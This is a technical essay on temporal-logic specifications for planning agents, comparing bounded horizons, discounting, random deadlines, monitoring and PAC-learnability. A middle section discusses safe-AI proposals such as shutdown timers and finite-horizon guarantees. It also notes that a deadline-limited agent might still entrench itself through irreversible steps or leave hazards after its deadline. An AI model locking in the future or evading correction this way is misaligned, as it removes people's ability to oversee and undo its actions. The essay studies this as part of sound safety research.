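This formula requires that, as long as the reactor is cool, it have at least a 99 per cent chance of staying cool for another 100 steps. If a step is a year, a reactor with a yearly hazard of 0.01 per cent meets the requirement (its chance is 0.99005), and one with a hazard of 1 per cent does not. Both reactors will eventually overheat. The requirement has no end date, but a reactor can still meet it because the formula limits only how fast the risk accumulates.

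Another reply is to keep the deadline fixed but require the run to end in a safe state. The owner could require that the reactor stay cool for 100 steps and be shut down and unloaded at step 100. Neglecting the reactor would then no longer satisfy the specification with probability 1, provided that an unserviced reactor under pressure does not count as shut down.

This works well if some state is safe forever, as an empty reactor may be. But the theorems on absorbing and invariant sets show that a system under unbounded random shocks may have no such state within its safe region. The owner then has to decide which final states are safe enough and for how long, and the deadline was meant to avoid that question about the far future. The new condition can also make the agent gamble. If an orderly shutdown takes two steps and only one is left, the agent will try an emergency stop that overheats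 the reactor four times in ten, since any other action is certain to fail.

**Shutdown at the deadline.** The agent itself can also stop, as in the plan for safe AI by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. Kolly and Segerie describe the plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*. The agent's reward turns negative after a set time unless it has moved in an orderly way to a shutdown state. This is a "shutdown timer" rather than a shutdown button because the designers fix the time in advance. A high-level system might run for a week at a time and the narrow agents under it for a minute, after which people can restart everything if they dislike the outcome.

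A timer prevents new actions after the deadline, but it doesn't stop the effects of earlier ones. If the operator switches off at step 100, the tank of waste still bursts at step 101, and there may be nobody on duty to deal with it. Restarting helps only while the damage is reversible. So the timer needs a condition on the state in which the agent leaves the world, and that condition again has to cover what happens after the deadline.

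### One deadline or a limit on every wait

If an owner wants a single delivery within ten steps, the requirement is F≤10 delivered, which is over after ten steps. An owner who wants a delivery at least every ten steps needs GF≤10 delivered, which limits each wait but never ends, so it is bounded in only one sense.

GF≤t p is stricter than plain GF p, however large t is. In *Asymptotic behaviour in temporal logic*, Asarin, Blockelet and colleagues (2014) asked how well a formula with time limits approximates the one without them as the limits grow. They give a sequence in which the gaps between occurrences of p last one step, then two, then three, and so on. It satisfies GF p but violates GF≤t p for every t. They also state that a random sequence does the same with probability 1.

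To prove this, let p be true at each step with probability r, independently of the other steps, where 0 < r < 1.

1. The probability that p fails at m given steps in a row is (1 − r)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as m grows. So for each step n, the probability that p never occurs from n onward is 0. There are only countably many choices of n, so with probability 1 there is always another p to come, and GF p holds.
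2. Now fix a limit t. As with the randomly delivering plant that scored 0 on GF_λ p, the sequence is certain to contain t + 1 steps in a row without p, because separate blocks of that length are independent and each lacks p with the same positive probability. At the first step of such a block, F≤t p is false.
3. Step 2 holds for every t, and there are countably many of these too. With probability 1, the sequence therefore violates every limit t at once. Its waits are unbounded, so GF_η p has the value 0 as well, for every discounting function η.

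A hard limit on every wait therefore gives a score of 0 to any plant whose deliveries are random in this way, however reliable it is. For example, a plant that delivers with probability 0.9 at each step and one that delivers with probability 0.5 are both certain to violate GF≤9 delivered, even though the first goes about 11 billion steps on average before its first gap of ten steps and the second goes about 2,000.

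A limit on the whole run distinguishes the two plants again. The probability of no gap of ten steps during the first million steps is about 0.9999 for the first plant and practically 0 for the second. For systems with random delays, a limit on each wait is therefore a useful score only when combined with a limit on the whole run or a tolerance for occasional failures.

Asarin and colleagues conclude that comparing sets of traces, or their probabilities, is too strict a test of closeness. They propose comparing how fast the number of possible prefixes of a satisfying trace grows with prefix length. For GF p, all 2ⁿ prefixes of length n are possible, so the growth rate, or entropy, is 1 bit per step. For GF≤t p, the rate is about 0.69 bits for t = 1 and 0.9993 for t = 9. It tends to 1 as t grows, so by this measure GF≤t p approximates GF p well when t is large.

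The bounded version of "eventually always" (FG p) does not approximate the original in entropy. If p has to be true forever from some step no later than t, only the first t steps are free, so there are at most 2ᵗ beginnings of any given length. The entropy is therefore 0 for every t, while the entropy of FG p is 1. An owner who ranks policies by probability also can't rely on the favourable result for GF p, because it counts all beginnings equally. A random plant still satisfies GF p with probability 1 and every bounded version with probability 0.

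### When the trace itself ends

A more radical way to bound the horizon is to evaluate the formula on a finite trace. Finite-trace LTL keeps the usual operators, but "always" and "eventually" range only over the steps up to the last one.

Take a trace whose last step is n. GF p requires that at every step, including step n, there be a p at that step or later. At step n the only candidate is step n itself, so p must be true there. Conversely, if p is true at step n, every earlier step has a p still to come. FG p requires some step from which p is true until the end, and any such stretch includes step n. Conversely, if p is true at step n, a stretch of one step is enough. On finite traces, therefore,

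GF p ≡ FG p ≡ "p is true at the last step".

On a finite trace, GF p and FG p both require only that p hold at the last step, although they differ on infinite traces. This is probably not what either formula was meant to require. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, a plant that delivers only at step 1,000 satisfies GF delivered, while one that delivers at every step except the last fails it. A pendulum controller can satisfy FG up by swinging the pendulum through the top at the final step, without having to hold it there.

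The next operator also changes. The last step has no next state, so X p and X ¬p are both false there, and ¬X p no longer means the same as X ¬p. An engineer who shortens the horizon therefore can't reuse the old formulas unchanged. The patrol formula has to set a limit on each wait or a minimum number of visits, and the pendulum formula has to state how long the pendulum must stay up. The owner has to supply these numbers, which the original formulas left out, and a defender of bounded horizons may well count that as a benefit.

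### Finite horizons in plans for safe AI

Some researchers want developers to deploy powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees, meaning a proof that, according to a model of the world, the probability of serious harm stays below a stated bound. davidad proposed an early plan of this kind in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI systems would write a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, and people would state what counts as safe. A model checker would verify an AI's policy against both before anyone deployed it.

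The safety conditions in this plan are measurable features of finite trajectories. davidad hypothesizes that people can find a set of features they understand such that, if all of them stay near 0, humanity is very likely to be safe from existential catastrophe. That conclusion also covers the time after a trajectory ends, so at least some of the features would have to show whether the world at the deadline is in a condition to stay safe, much like a requirement on the final state.

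davidad's reason for limiting the horizon has little to do with discounting or with ease of computation. A time limit is supposed to prevent lock-in, in which an AI fixes the future in a form that people can't later change. An agent that gains nothing after its deadline has no motive of its own to hold on to power beyond it. davidad suggests that the coalition in charge might set the limit for the top-level policy at "some number of decades". It would weigh the harm that some kinds of lock-in could do in that period against the time needed to solve alignment more ambitiously. The system is a stopgap, and davidad does not propose that humanity defer to it forever.

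The design deliberately makes the agent indifferent to what happens after the deadline, even though the same indifference lets a neglected reactor explode at step 101. Such an agent has no reason to entrench itself for the time after the deadline, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so if an irreversible step improves its score before then. The time limit removes one motive for lock-in, and the safety features would have to rule out the rest.

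The right length is also uncertain. Kolly and Segerie, whose account davidad proofread, report optimism about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks. They compare this to protecting someone's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which takes no understanding of music. They warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. A longer horizon covers more of the harm, but the conditions must keep people safe for longer and the world model must be more accurate, since its errors can add up with every step.

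Finite horizons reappeared in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis for a British government programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple later noted that this thesis had made most of the earlier draft obsolete. One aim of the programme was to train policies for particular tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, with "finite-horizon safety guarantees". A typical property has the form "if A is true at time t₀, then the probability that B is true at time t₁ lies within a certain range". Whether B is true depends only on the state at t₁, so a harm between t₀ and t₁ counts only if it leaves a trace in that state, as an injury usually does but a brief overheating may not.

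Dalrymple also wanted a backup policy that would take over whenever the system could not verify the main one. The backup would perform less well but satisfy the safety specification in a wider range of situations. If the system repeats this check during operation, the design resembles a rolling window with a safe state to retreat to. It has the same limit, because the check has to fail early enough for the backup to work.

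ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that was to train these policies. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so many of the abilities the programme was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its applications are now mainly in cybersecurity, and on its *Safeguarded AI* page ARIA invites proposals for critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties.

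The revised thesis no longer mentions finite-horizon guarantees. Ammann describes specifications as probabilistic claims in temporal logic and comparisons to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The temporal-logic claims may or may not have a deadline. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active work on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. These certificates are functions of the system's state whose expected value does not rise as the system runs, and some can bound the probability of a violation over an infinite horizon.

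## How the three criteria are related and where they rank policies differently

For a requirement with a single "eventually" or "always", each of the three criteria is the probability of success by some deadline. The deadline is fixed for a bounded formula, infinite for an undiscounted satisfaction probability, and drawn at random for a discounted value.

### A deadline drawn at random

Suppose that at every step, starting with step 0, time runs out with probability 1 − λ. Let K be the last step that counts. Time runs out at step k if it has lasted through the k steps before, so

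P(K = k) = (1 − λ)λᵏ and P(K ≥ n) = λⁿ.

If p first becomes true at step n, the trace meets the deadline when K ≥ n, which has probability λⁿ. That is the value discounted LTL gives to F_λ p. Averaging over the traces of a policy, with K independent of what the plant does, gives

E[F_λ p] = (1 − λ) P(F≤0 p) + (1 − λ)λ P(F≤1 p) + (1 − λ)λ² P(F≤2 p) + …

The expected discounted value is therefore a weighted average of the bounded-horizon probabilities, and the same holds for "always". If p first fails at step n, it holds through step K when K < n. The probability that K < n is 1 − λⁿ, which is the value of G_λ p. With λ = 0.99, the deadline averages 99 steps, with about half the weight on deadlines of 68 steps or fewer and about 1 per cent on deadlines of 459 or more.

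The constant risk that the authorities would close the plant had the same effect. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives the example of a robot that can break down.

The random deadline K also explains why discounting produces no last-minute gambles. An operator with a fixed deadline of 100 steps switches to "fast" for the last five, but an operator who doesn't know K can't tell when the last five steps begin. Until time runs out, the time remaining always has the same distribution as at the start.

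Other distributions of the deadline K give other discount functions. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) weights a reward at step h by P(H ≥ h), where H is the random length of the episode. Almagor and colleagues allow the discounting function 1/(i + 1), which similarly corresponds to a deadline with P(K ≥ i) = 1/(i + 1). If time has not run out before step k, the chance that it runs out at step k is then 1/(k + 2), which falls from one half at step 0 to one in a hundred at step 98. An operator who reaches step 98 is likely to have many steps left, so the best action may change over time.

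### Geometric LTL

Littman and colleagues built a logic on random deadlines, which they call geometric LTL. Each temporal operator expires with a constant probability per step. F_λ p is true if p occurs before the operator expires, and G_λ p is true if p holds until it does. (Here λ is the probability that the operator survives a step.)

To find a policy, the method first turns the formula into a small MDP. For G_λ safe, this MDP has a waiting state, an accepting state and a rejecting state. An unsafe step leads to rejection. A safe step leads to acceptance with probability 1 − λ, when the operator expires without a violation, and otherwise back to waiting. The method then combines this MDP with the environment model and gives a reward of 1 for acceptance, so that standard algorithms can solve the result. Unlike a fixed deadline, random expiry needs no extra states to count time.

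One of their examples is a grid of 25 cells in which an agent must reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then reach a green cell. The combined MDP has 98 states. The optimal agent walks around a blue wall to reach red, then goes straight through the wall to green, because the ban on blue ends once it reaches red.

Geometric LTL preserves one ranking that discounted rewards could not reproduce. It ranks the gamble that may trap the agent forever above the one-step detour through a bad state, as long as the gamble has some chance of success, because the detour scores 0. Geometric LTL discounts the outcome of the whole formula instead of adding up bad steps.

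Alur and colleagues objected that the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL was unclear. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) defined it formally in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. Each operator in the formula has its own sequence of independent coin tosses, one per step, which determine when it expires. For a single operator applied to a basic fact, this gives λⁿ for "eventually" and 1 − λⁿ for "always", as in discounted LTL.

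### Where the link breaks

The three criteria no longer agree once a formula has two temporal operators. For example, p might first become true at step n of a trace, and q might first fail at a later step m. Discounted LTL then gives F_λ p ∧ G_λ q the smaller of the two operators' values, min(λⁿ, 1 − λᵐ). If both operators share one deadline K, the trace succeeds when n ≤ K < m, which has probability λⁿ − λᵐ. If each operator has a separate deadline, as in geometric LTL, the two probabilities multiply to λⁿ(1 − λᵐ).

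If two events have probabilities x and y, the probability that both happen is at least x + y − 1 and at most the smaller of x and y. These bounds put the three criteria in order. A shared deadline gives the lowest possible value, because "eventually" needs a late deadline and "always" needs an early one. Discounted LTL gives the highest possible value, as if one deadline came late exactly when the other came early.

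The choice can change which trace ranks higher. The table compares the options for F_λ delivered ∧ G_λ ¬hot with λ = 0.99, in a plant that keeps running after its first delivery.

| Trace | Discounted LTL | Shared deadline | Separate deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers at step 10, overheats at step 234 | 0.904 | 0.809 | 0.818 |
| Delivers at step 15, overheats at step 500 | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.854 |

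Discounted LTL ranks the trace that overheats at step 234 higher, because the time of overheating does not affect the score. Under either kind of random deadline, the other trace ranks higher, because its 266 additional safe steps outweigh a delivery that comes five steps later.

A shared deadline also prevents contradictions from getting positive scores. For any K, p cannot hold through step K and also fail by step K, so G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p has probability 0. The same formula can score up to 0.25 with separate deadlines and up to 0.5 in discounted LTL.

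Nesting widens the gap between the values. Suppose a plant delivers at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the formula is G_λ F_λ delivered with λ = 0.99. In discounted LTL, only the worst wait counts. It causes a shortfall of 0.01 at step 1, so the score is 0.99. In geometric LTL, every wait adds to the risk of failure. F can expire at any odd step, when the plant is between deliveries, and this makes the formula false unless G has expired earlier. G can expire at any step, but F's expiry matters only at every second one, so G expires first about two times in three and the score is 0.67.

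One can also let the trace itself end at step K. On a finite trace, GF delivered requires only a delivery at the last step. If d_k is 1 when the plant delivers at step k and 0 when it does not, the probability is

(1 − λ)(d₀ + λd₁ + λ²d₂ + …),

which is the ordinary discounted reward for deliveries, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The plant that delivers at every second step scores 0.50. So "discounting" a recurring requirement can mean at least three different things, and an engineer who reports a score has to say which.

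### Discount factors close to 1

Many engineers discount only mildly and hope to stay close to the undiscounted ranking. Write λ = 1 − δ with δ small, and let T be the step at which p first becomes true, with T = ∞ if it never does. For a finite T, (1 − δ)ᵀ is about 1 − δT. Averaging over the successful traces gives

E[F_λ p] ≈ P(T < ∞) − δ E[T; T < ∞],

where E[T; T < ∞] is the average of T with unsuccessful traces counted as 0. The first term is the undiscounted satisfaction probability. The second is a small charge for delay, and the error is at most δ² times half the average of T(T − 1) over the same traces.

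In a finite MDP, some optimal policy for F_λ p always takes the same action in the same state. There are finitely many such policies, so for small enough δ any difference in probability between them outweighs the penalty for delay. The optimal policy then maximises the probability first and speed second, as it does under the criterion that breaks ties by speed.

For "always", let T be the step of the first violation. The value becomes

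E[G_λ safe] ≈ P(T = ∞) + δ E[T; T < ∞].

Mild discounting thus ranks policies first by their chance of permanent safety and then, among policies with the same chance, by how late violations occur, with later ones ranked higher. With δ = 0.000001, the reactors with yearly hazards of 1 and 0.01 per cent score about 0.0001 and 0.01, so the safer one ranks slightly higher.

How small δ must be depends on the plant. In the three-state plant, "always fast" scores 0.5λ/(1 − 0.4λ) and "always slow" scores 0.1λ/(1 − 0.89λ). These scores are equal at λ = 80/81, or about 0.988. The action "very slow" raises the success probability by 0.0083 and the average delay by about 833 steps, counting failures as 0 delay. Dividing the increase in probability by the increase in delay gives a break-even δ of about 0.00001.

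| Discount factor | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.988 | always fast |
| 0.988 to 0.99999 | always slow |
| Above 0.99999 | always very slow |

An owner who chose λ = 0.999 as "nearly undiscounted" would still be maximising a different objective from the undiscounted satisfaction probability. Raising λ enough to recover the undiscounted optimum would also bring back its hundredfold delay.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1 such that any policy optimal for a discount factor above the threshold is Blackwell optimal. For the plant with "very slow", this threshold is the 0.99999 in the table. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends such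 thresholds to two-player games. A discount factor is close enough to 1 for the game if it is close enough for every MDP obtained by fixing one player's policy.

An engineer can also compute the two-level optimum directly, using the method in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023). The method first discards every action that lowers the best chance of reaching the goal. It then multiplies each remaining transition probability by the best success probability after the step and divides by the best success probability before it. The new probabilities are conditional on success, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can minimise the average number of steps in successful runs.

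The test case was a robot crossing slippery ice between holes. The model checker Storm, set to maximize only the satisfaction probability, returned a policy that took 345 steps on average to reach the goal. Another policy with the same probability took 34, and the undiscounted criterion ranks the two equally. Across 100 random maps, Storm's policy took at least ten times as long as necessary on 69 per cent and at least a thousand times as long on 23 per cent.

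Discounting F p penalises delay only in successful runs. For tasks in which some failures are unavoidable, *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) proposed first maximising the probability of reaching the goal, then minimising cost. As *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) explains, that criterion ignores the cost of failed runs, and a later alternative counts their cost until the goal is out of reach. Discounting F p treats failed runs as the 2012 criterion does. An owner who pays wages on every day of a run that eventually fails would want the later criterion, which no choice of λ provides.

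### The same limit in language models

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove a matching theorem for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, success is a correct answer, and no run exceeds H steps. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful runs last L steps on average, its discounted score is

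p(1 − δ(L − 1)), with an error of at most δ²(H − 1)(H − 2)/2.

Every Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest available accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful runs. L − 1 appears instead of L because the count starts from the first token.

In their experiments, the researchers discounted only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens. Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct then answered school mathematics problems in an average of 170 tokens instead of 218, with an accuracy of 91.1 per cent in both cases. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-4 shortened its answers by a third, while its accuracy fell from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent. For each model, the researchers reported the discount factor that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. The results therefore suggest that some discount factor can shorten answers on these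 tasks with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that every mild factor will. Discounting a smaller model more heavily made its answers shorter but could lower its accuracy.

### Discounting a reward paid at the end

Many learning systems give a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the trace satisfied the formula, and no reward otherwise. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) works out when discounting this reward changes the ranking of policies. If every episode lasts H steps, each policy's discounted return is λᴴ times its satisfaction probability, so the ranking stays the same.

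If an episode lasts at most H steps and stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails for good, a success at step T gives a return of λᵀ, so earlier successes count for more. The expected return then lies between λᴴ P(φ) and P(φ). Adalat and colleagues show that a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps it within ξ of the satisfaction probability under every policy. For H = 100 and ξ = 0.01, λ must be at least about 0.9999. No policy can then have a higher expected return than one whose satisfaction probability is more than 0.01 higher. On an infinite horizon, no λ below 1 guarantees this for all plants, because a success can come arbitrarily late.

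For safety, discounting the final reward is different from using G_λ. Suppose an episode stops with reward 0 at the first violation, and otherwise runs to step H and gets reward 1. Every successful episode then lasts H steps, so the score is λᴴ times the probability of a safe episode. Adding the discount factor therefore doesn't reward longer survival before a violation. A reactor that overheats at step H − 1 gets the same reward, 0, as one that overheats at step 1, whereas G_λ gives the later accident a higher score.

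### Three policies under four criteria

The criteria now distinguish the three policies for G safe. Policy A violates the specification at step 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never does, policy B always violates it at step 100, and policy C has a 1 per cent chance of violating it at each step from step 1, if it has not already done so.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
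| Undiscounted probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
| Discounted, λ = 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.634 | 0.503 | B, A, C |
| No violation in the first 50 steps | 0.5 | 1 | 0.605 | B, C, A |
| No violation in the first 200 steps | 0.5 | 0 | 0.134 | A, C, B |

A's chance of meeting a deadline is 0.5 for every deadline from step 1 on, because all its risk comes at once. C's chance shrinks steadily and drops below 0.5 at step 69, so C ranks above A only for deadlines up to 68. B is certain to meet any deadline up to step 99 but always misses later ones, so it falls from first place to last when the deadline moves from 99 to 100.

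The discounted scores average over all these deadlines. B's score of 0.634 is the total weight on deadlines up to 99. Those deadlines add 0.199 to B's lead over C, and the later ones, at which C always does better, subtract only 0.067. B scores higher than C for every λ between 0 and 1 because the spread in the dates of C's violations lowers its G_λ.

Policy A ranks last for λ below about 0.9899, second from there up to about 0.9930, and first above that. The average random deadline rises only from 98 to 142 steps between these two thresholds. As λ approaches 1, A stays first, as it is without discounting. B stays slightly ahead of C, but both scores tend to 0.

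If the owner knows only the average length of the run, many distributions of deadlines are possible. In *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2018) treat a fixed deadline and a constant chance of stopping as two special cases, and also study the worst distribution with a given average. They prove that there is always a worst distribution with at most two possible deadlines. On a graph without chance, the best plan for a fixed deadline may have to count steps, but for the worst case there is always a best plan that takes the same edge every time it leaves a given vertex. The worst case is much harder to compute in systems governed by chance, according to *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* (2021).

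Suppose the average deadline is 50 steps. B does worst when the deadline is step 0 half the time and step 100 half the time, which gives it a score of 0.5. A's worst-case score is also 0.5, since the deadline can always fall after step 1. Spreading out the deadlines only helps C, so its worst case is a fixed deadline of 50, which gives it a score of 0.605. C is therefore the best choice for this owner, although it doesn't come first under any of the four criteria in the table.

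## Whether it matters that satisfaction cannot be observed in finite time

An observer of the plant sees only a finite prefix of its run, but an undiscounted satisfaction probability concerns the whole trace. People object to this in three ways. Nobody can confirm that a plant has satisfied GF delivered. No finite set of data is sure to identify a good policy. And a tiny error in the model can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. These objections need separate answers. For example, an owner who knows the plant's transition probabilities exactly still can't confirm the outcome, but needs no data to find a good policy and has no model error.

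### What a monitor can report

A monitor is a program that runs alongside a system, reads its states one by one and reports whether the run satisfies a formula. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed that it give one of three verdicts. It reports a final verdict of "true" once every continuation of the states read so far satisfies the formula, or "false" once every continuation violates it, and reports "undecided" until then.

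| Requirement | Verdicts the monitor can reach | Traces on which it stays undecided forever |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver within 100 steps | true, false | none |
| F delivered | true | those that never deliver |
| G ¬hot | false | those that never overheat |
| G ¬hot ∧ F delivered | false | those that never overheat |
| GF delivered | neither | all |

A monitor for GF delivered is useless, because no prefix can confirm or refute the formula. So is a monitor for G(request → F response), the usual way to require that every request get an answer. Such formulas are common. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018) reports that 44 per cent of the formulas in Bauer's experiments have some prefix after which the monitor can never output "true" or "false".

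"Undecided" doesn't behave like a third truth value, because the verdicts on two formulas don't always determine the verdict on their disjunction. Before the plant has taken any steps, F hot and F ¬hot are both undecided, but F hot ∨ F ¬hot is already true, since the reactor must be either hot or not hot at the start. F hot ∨ F delivered also joins two undecided formulas, but it is undecided. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, avoid this difficulty by assigning each formula two sets of traces, those that establish it and those that refute it. Each set includes the finite prefixes that are already enough to establish or refute the formula. They prove that the infinite traces in a set determine which prefixes belong to it. Three-valued monitoring is therefore ordinary LTL presented differently, and "undecided" describes what an observer knows so far,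 while the trace itself either satisfies GF delivered or violates it.

Amjad and colleagues also characterise the formulas that a monitor can decide on every trace after finitely many steps, meaning that every satisfying trace has a prefix that confirms it and every violating trace has a prefix that refutes it. For LTL, these are exactly the finitary formulas. Each such formula has a fixed limit on the number of steps needed. If it did not, undecided prefixes could be arbitrarily long. A formula mentions finitely many basic facts, so each prefix has only finitely many different next steps, and at least one of them would again have arbitrarily long undecided extensions. Choosing such a step every time would produce an infinite trace that no prefix decides.

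Some researchers have tried to make monitors more informative by changing their verdicts. Mascle and colleagues use a logic with five truth values, in which the value of G p records whether p holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once or not at all. Suppose a drone must stay stable but wobbles at take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a violation and nothing further, while theirs reports a partial violation and later a partial success. All the formulas from Bauer's experiments count as monitorable under this scheme. But the added information is about the prefix, and once the drone has been both stable and unstable, no prefix can show whether it will be stable from some point on or only infinitely often.

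Another proposal replaces "undecided" with a provisional verdict, which the monitor gets by treating the prefix as a complete trace. On a finite trace, GF delivered is true exactly when delivered is true at the last step. If a plant delivered at every second step, the provisional verdict would therefore change at every step, even though the plant satisfies the requirement.

### Unobservable outcomes with exact probabilities

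A finite, known model determines the exact probability of GF delivered, whatever a monitor can report. The five-state plant that makes two products has a maximum satisfaction probability of 0.95. Under the optimal policy, the reactor overheats during start-up in 5 per cent of runs, and a monitor reports "false". In the other 95 per cent, the monitor never gives a verdict, but an owner who knows the model and the policy knows that both products will keep coming. The owner can work this out from the transition probabilities, just as anyone can work out that a fair coin will almost surely land heads infinitely often without tossing it forever.

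So the outcome is meaningful even though it cannot be observed. Caring about it is not odd, since people who write wills also care about events they will never observe.

A critic can still object that utilities should describe choices among gambles, and that nobody could ever settle a gamble on GF delivered. A bet on F delivered could be settled if delivery happened, but never if it didn't. This is a fair point about measurement, because an owner's preferences over such outcomes show only in hypothetical choices. But it favours finitary formulas less than it seems to. "No overheating for 10,000 years" is finitary, yet no one now alive could collect on a bet that it holds.

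### Monitoring a discounted value

Discounting doesn't make the score fully observable. Suppose λ is 1/2, so deliveries at successive steps are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the owner requires a total of at least 1/2. A plant that misses the first delivery and makes all the others reaches exactly 1/2. After any number of deliveries, one more miss would leave the total below 1/2, so the monitor never reaches a verdict.

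Cano, Henzinger and colleagues study this problem in general in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (2026). Their monitor reads a stream of bounded numbers and must determine, for each step, whether the discounted sum around that step lies in a target interval. Outside trivial cases, no fixed number of further observations is enough for every stream. The number of undecided steps can therefore grow without limit, and exact monitoring is impossible with finite memory.

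An approximate monitor, which may give either verdict when the true value is within ε of the boundary, needs only a limited wait. For a forward-looking discounted average of zeros and ones, the wait is the smallest τ for which

λ^(τ+1) ≤ 2ε.

With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the wait is 389 steps. The monitor keeps one running sum for each step that doesn't have a verdict yet, and Cano and colleagues prove that some tasks with a wait of k steps require storing at least k numbers.

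The values of formulas show the same contrast. After 459 safe steps with λ = 0.99, the value of G_λ safe must end up between 0.99 and 1, while the value of G safe could still be 0 or 1. The discounted range is narrow because the remaining steps get little weight, not because we know more about the reactor's future. It therefore doesn't reassure an owner who cares about step 10,000 as much as step 10.

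Discounting can even make estimation harder when the monitor has to estimate the underlying chances of delivery, not just record the deliveries that occurred. Only the first few hundred steps carry much weight at λ = 0.99, so luck in those steps never averages out. Cano and colleagues' error bound for a single verdict at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.10 either way on a scale from 0 to 1, however long the monitor runs. They prove that, apart from a constant factor, no method can do better without further assumptions. The error disappears only as the discount factor approaches 1.

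### Two environments that look the same

Most owners don't know the transition probabilities and have to estimate them from data. A standard requirement for a learning algorithm is that it be "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any tolerance ε and failure chance δ, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. It must do this in every environment, using a number of samples that depends only on the objective, ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. In 2021 Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if the formula is finitary.

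Their argument uses two environments, each with a start state, a goal and a trap. In the start state the agent has two actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | reaches the goal with probability p | falls into the trap with probability p |
| Environment B | falls into the trap with probability p | reaches the goal with probability p |

Otherwise the agent stays in the start state and can act again. Once it reaches the goal or the trap, it can never leave. For F goal, the best policy in A always takes action 1 and succeeds with probability 1, however small p is. The same policy succeeds with probability 0 in B.

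1. Under any policy, the success probabilities in A and B add up to 1. The agent is certain to leave the start state at some step, and the action that takes it to the goal in one environment takes it to the trap in the other. No policy can therefore score above one half in both.
2. Until the learner sees a transition out of the start state, its data have the same probability in A and in B. It can do no better than guess.
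3. The chance of seeing such a transition in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 100,000 samples, that is 9.5 per cent.

In at least one of the two environments, then, the learner finds a good policy with probability at most 0.095 + 0.905/2, or about 55 per cent. To get the failure chance down to δ, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is about 1.6 million when p is one in a million and 1.6 billion when p is one in a billion. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number chosen in advance is enough. Clever exploration doesn't help, because the bound holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state at will.

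### The obstacle is the infinite horizon

The same two environments defeat a learner whose objective is G ¬trap. The agent always ends up in the goal or in the trap, so avoiding the trap forever has the same probability as reaching the goal. But G ¬trap is a safety property, so an observer can see a violation as soon as it happens. The difficulty therefore can't come from liveness alone, or from successes that can't be confirmed in finite time.

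For both F goal and G ¬trap, the decisive event can come arbitrarily late. Yang and colleagues show that every formula that is not finitary has this feature. Such a formula has a repeating trace that, after any number of repetitions, can still switch to an ending that reverses the result. For GF p, one such trace has p at every step, and the reversing ending has no p. They build the two environments for a given formula by having the start state produce the repeating pattern. One exit then continues the pattern forever, and the other leads to the reversing ending. A policy satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the correct exit, so the lower bound for F goal carries over. A concurrent paper by Rajeev Alur and others proved only that some safety requirement is unlearnable, whereas this construction works for every non-finitary formula.

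A deadline removes the obstacle because the learner can meet its guarantee without finding out which action is safe. With p = 10⁻⁶, the wrong action leads to the trap within 100 steps with a probability of only 0.0001, so a learner that guesses wrong is still within 0.0001 of the best score for G≤100 ¬trap.

The positive half of the theorem turns a finitary formula into a reward at the end of H steps and then applies an existing algorithm. The bound on the number of samples has terms that grow with H³ and H⁴, so doubling the horizon can multiply those terms by 8 and 16. In theory, "deliver within a billion steps" is learnable and "eventually deliver" is not, but the difference would be of little use in practice.

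The theorem shows that no fixed number of trials lets an engineer who knows nothing about an environment's probabilities guarantee a near-optimal policy for G safe. This limit on learning gives the owner no reason to care less about the trap. It is also consistent with proofs that a learning method converges in the limit, such as the one for Kazemi and colleagues' average-reward method, because convergence alone doesn't establish how many samples are enough.

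### How existing learners fared

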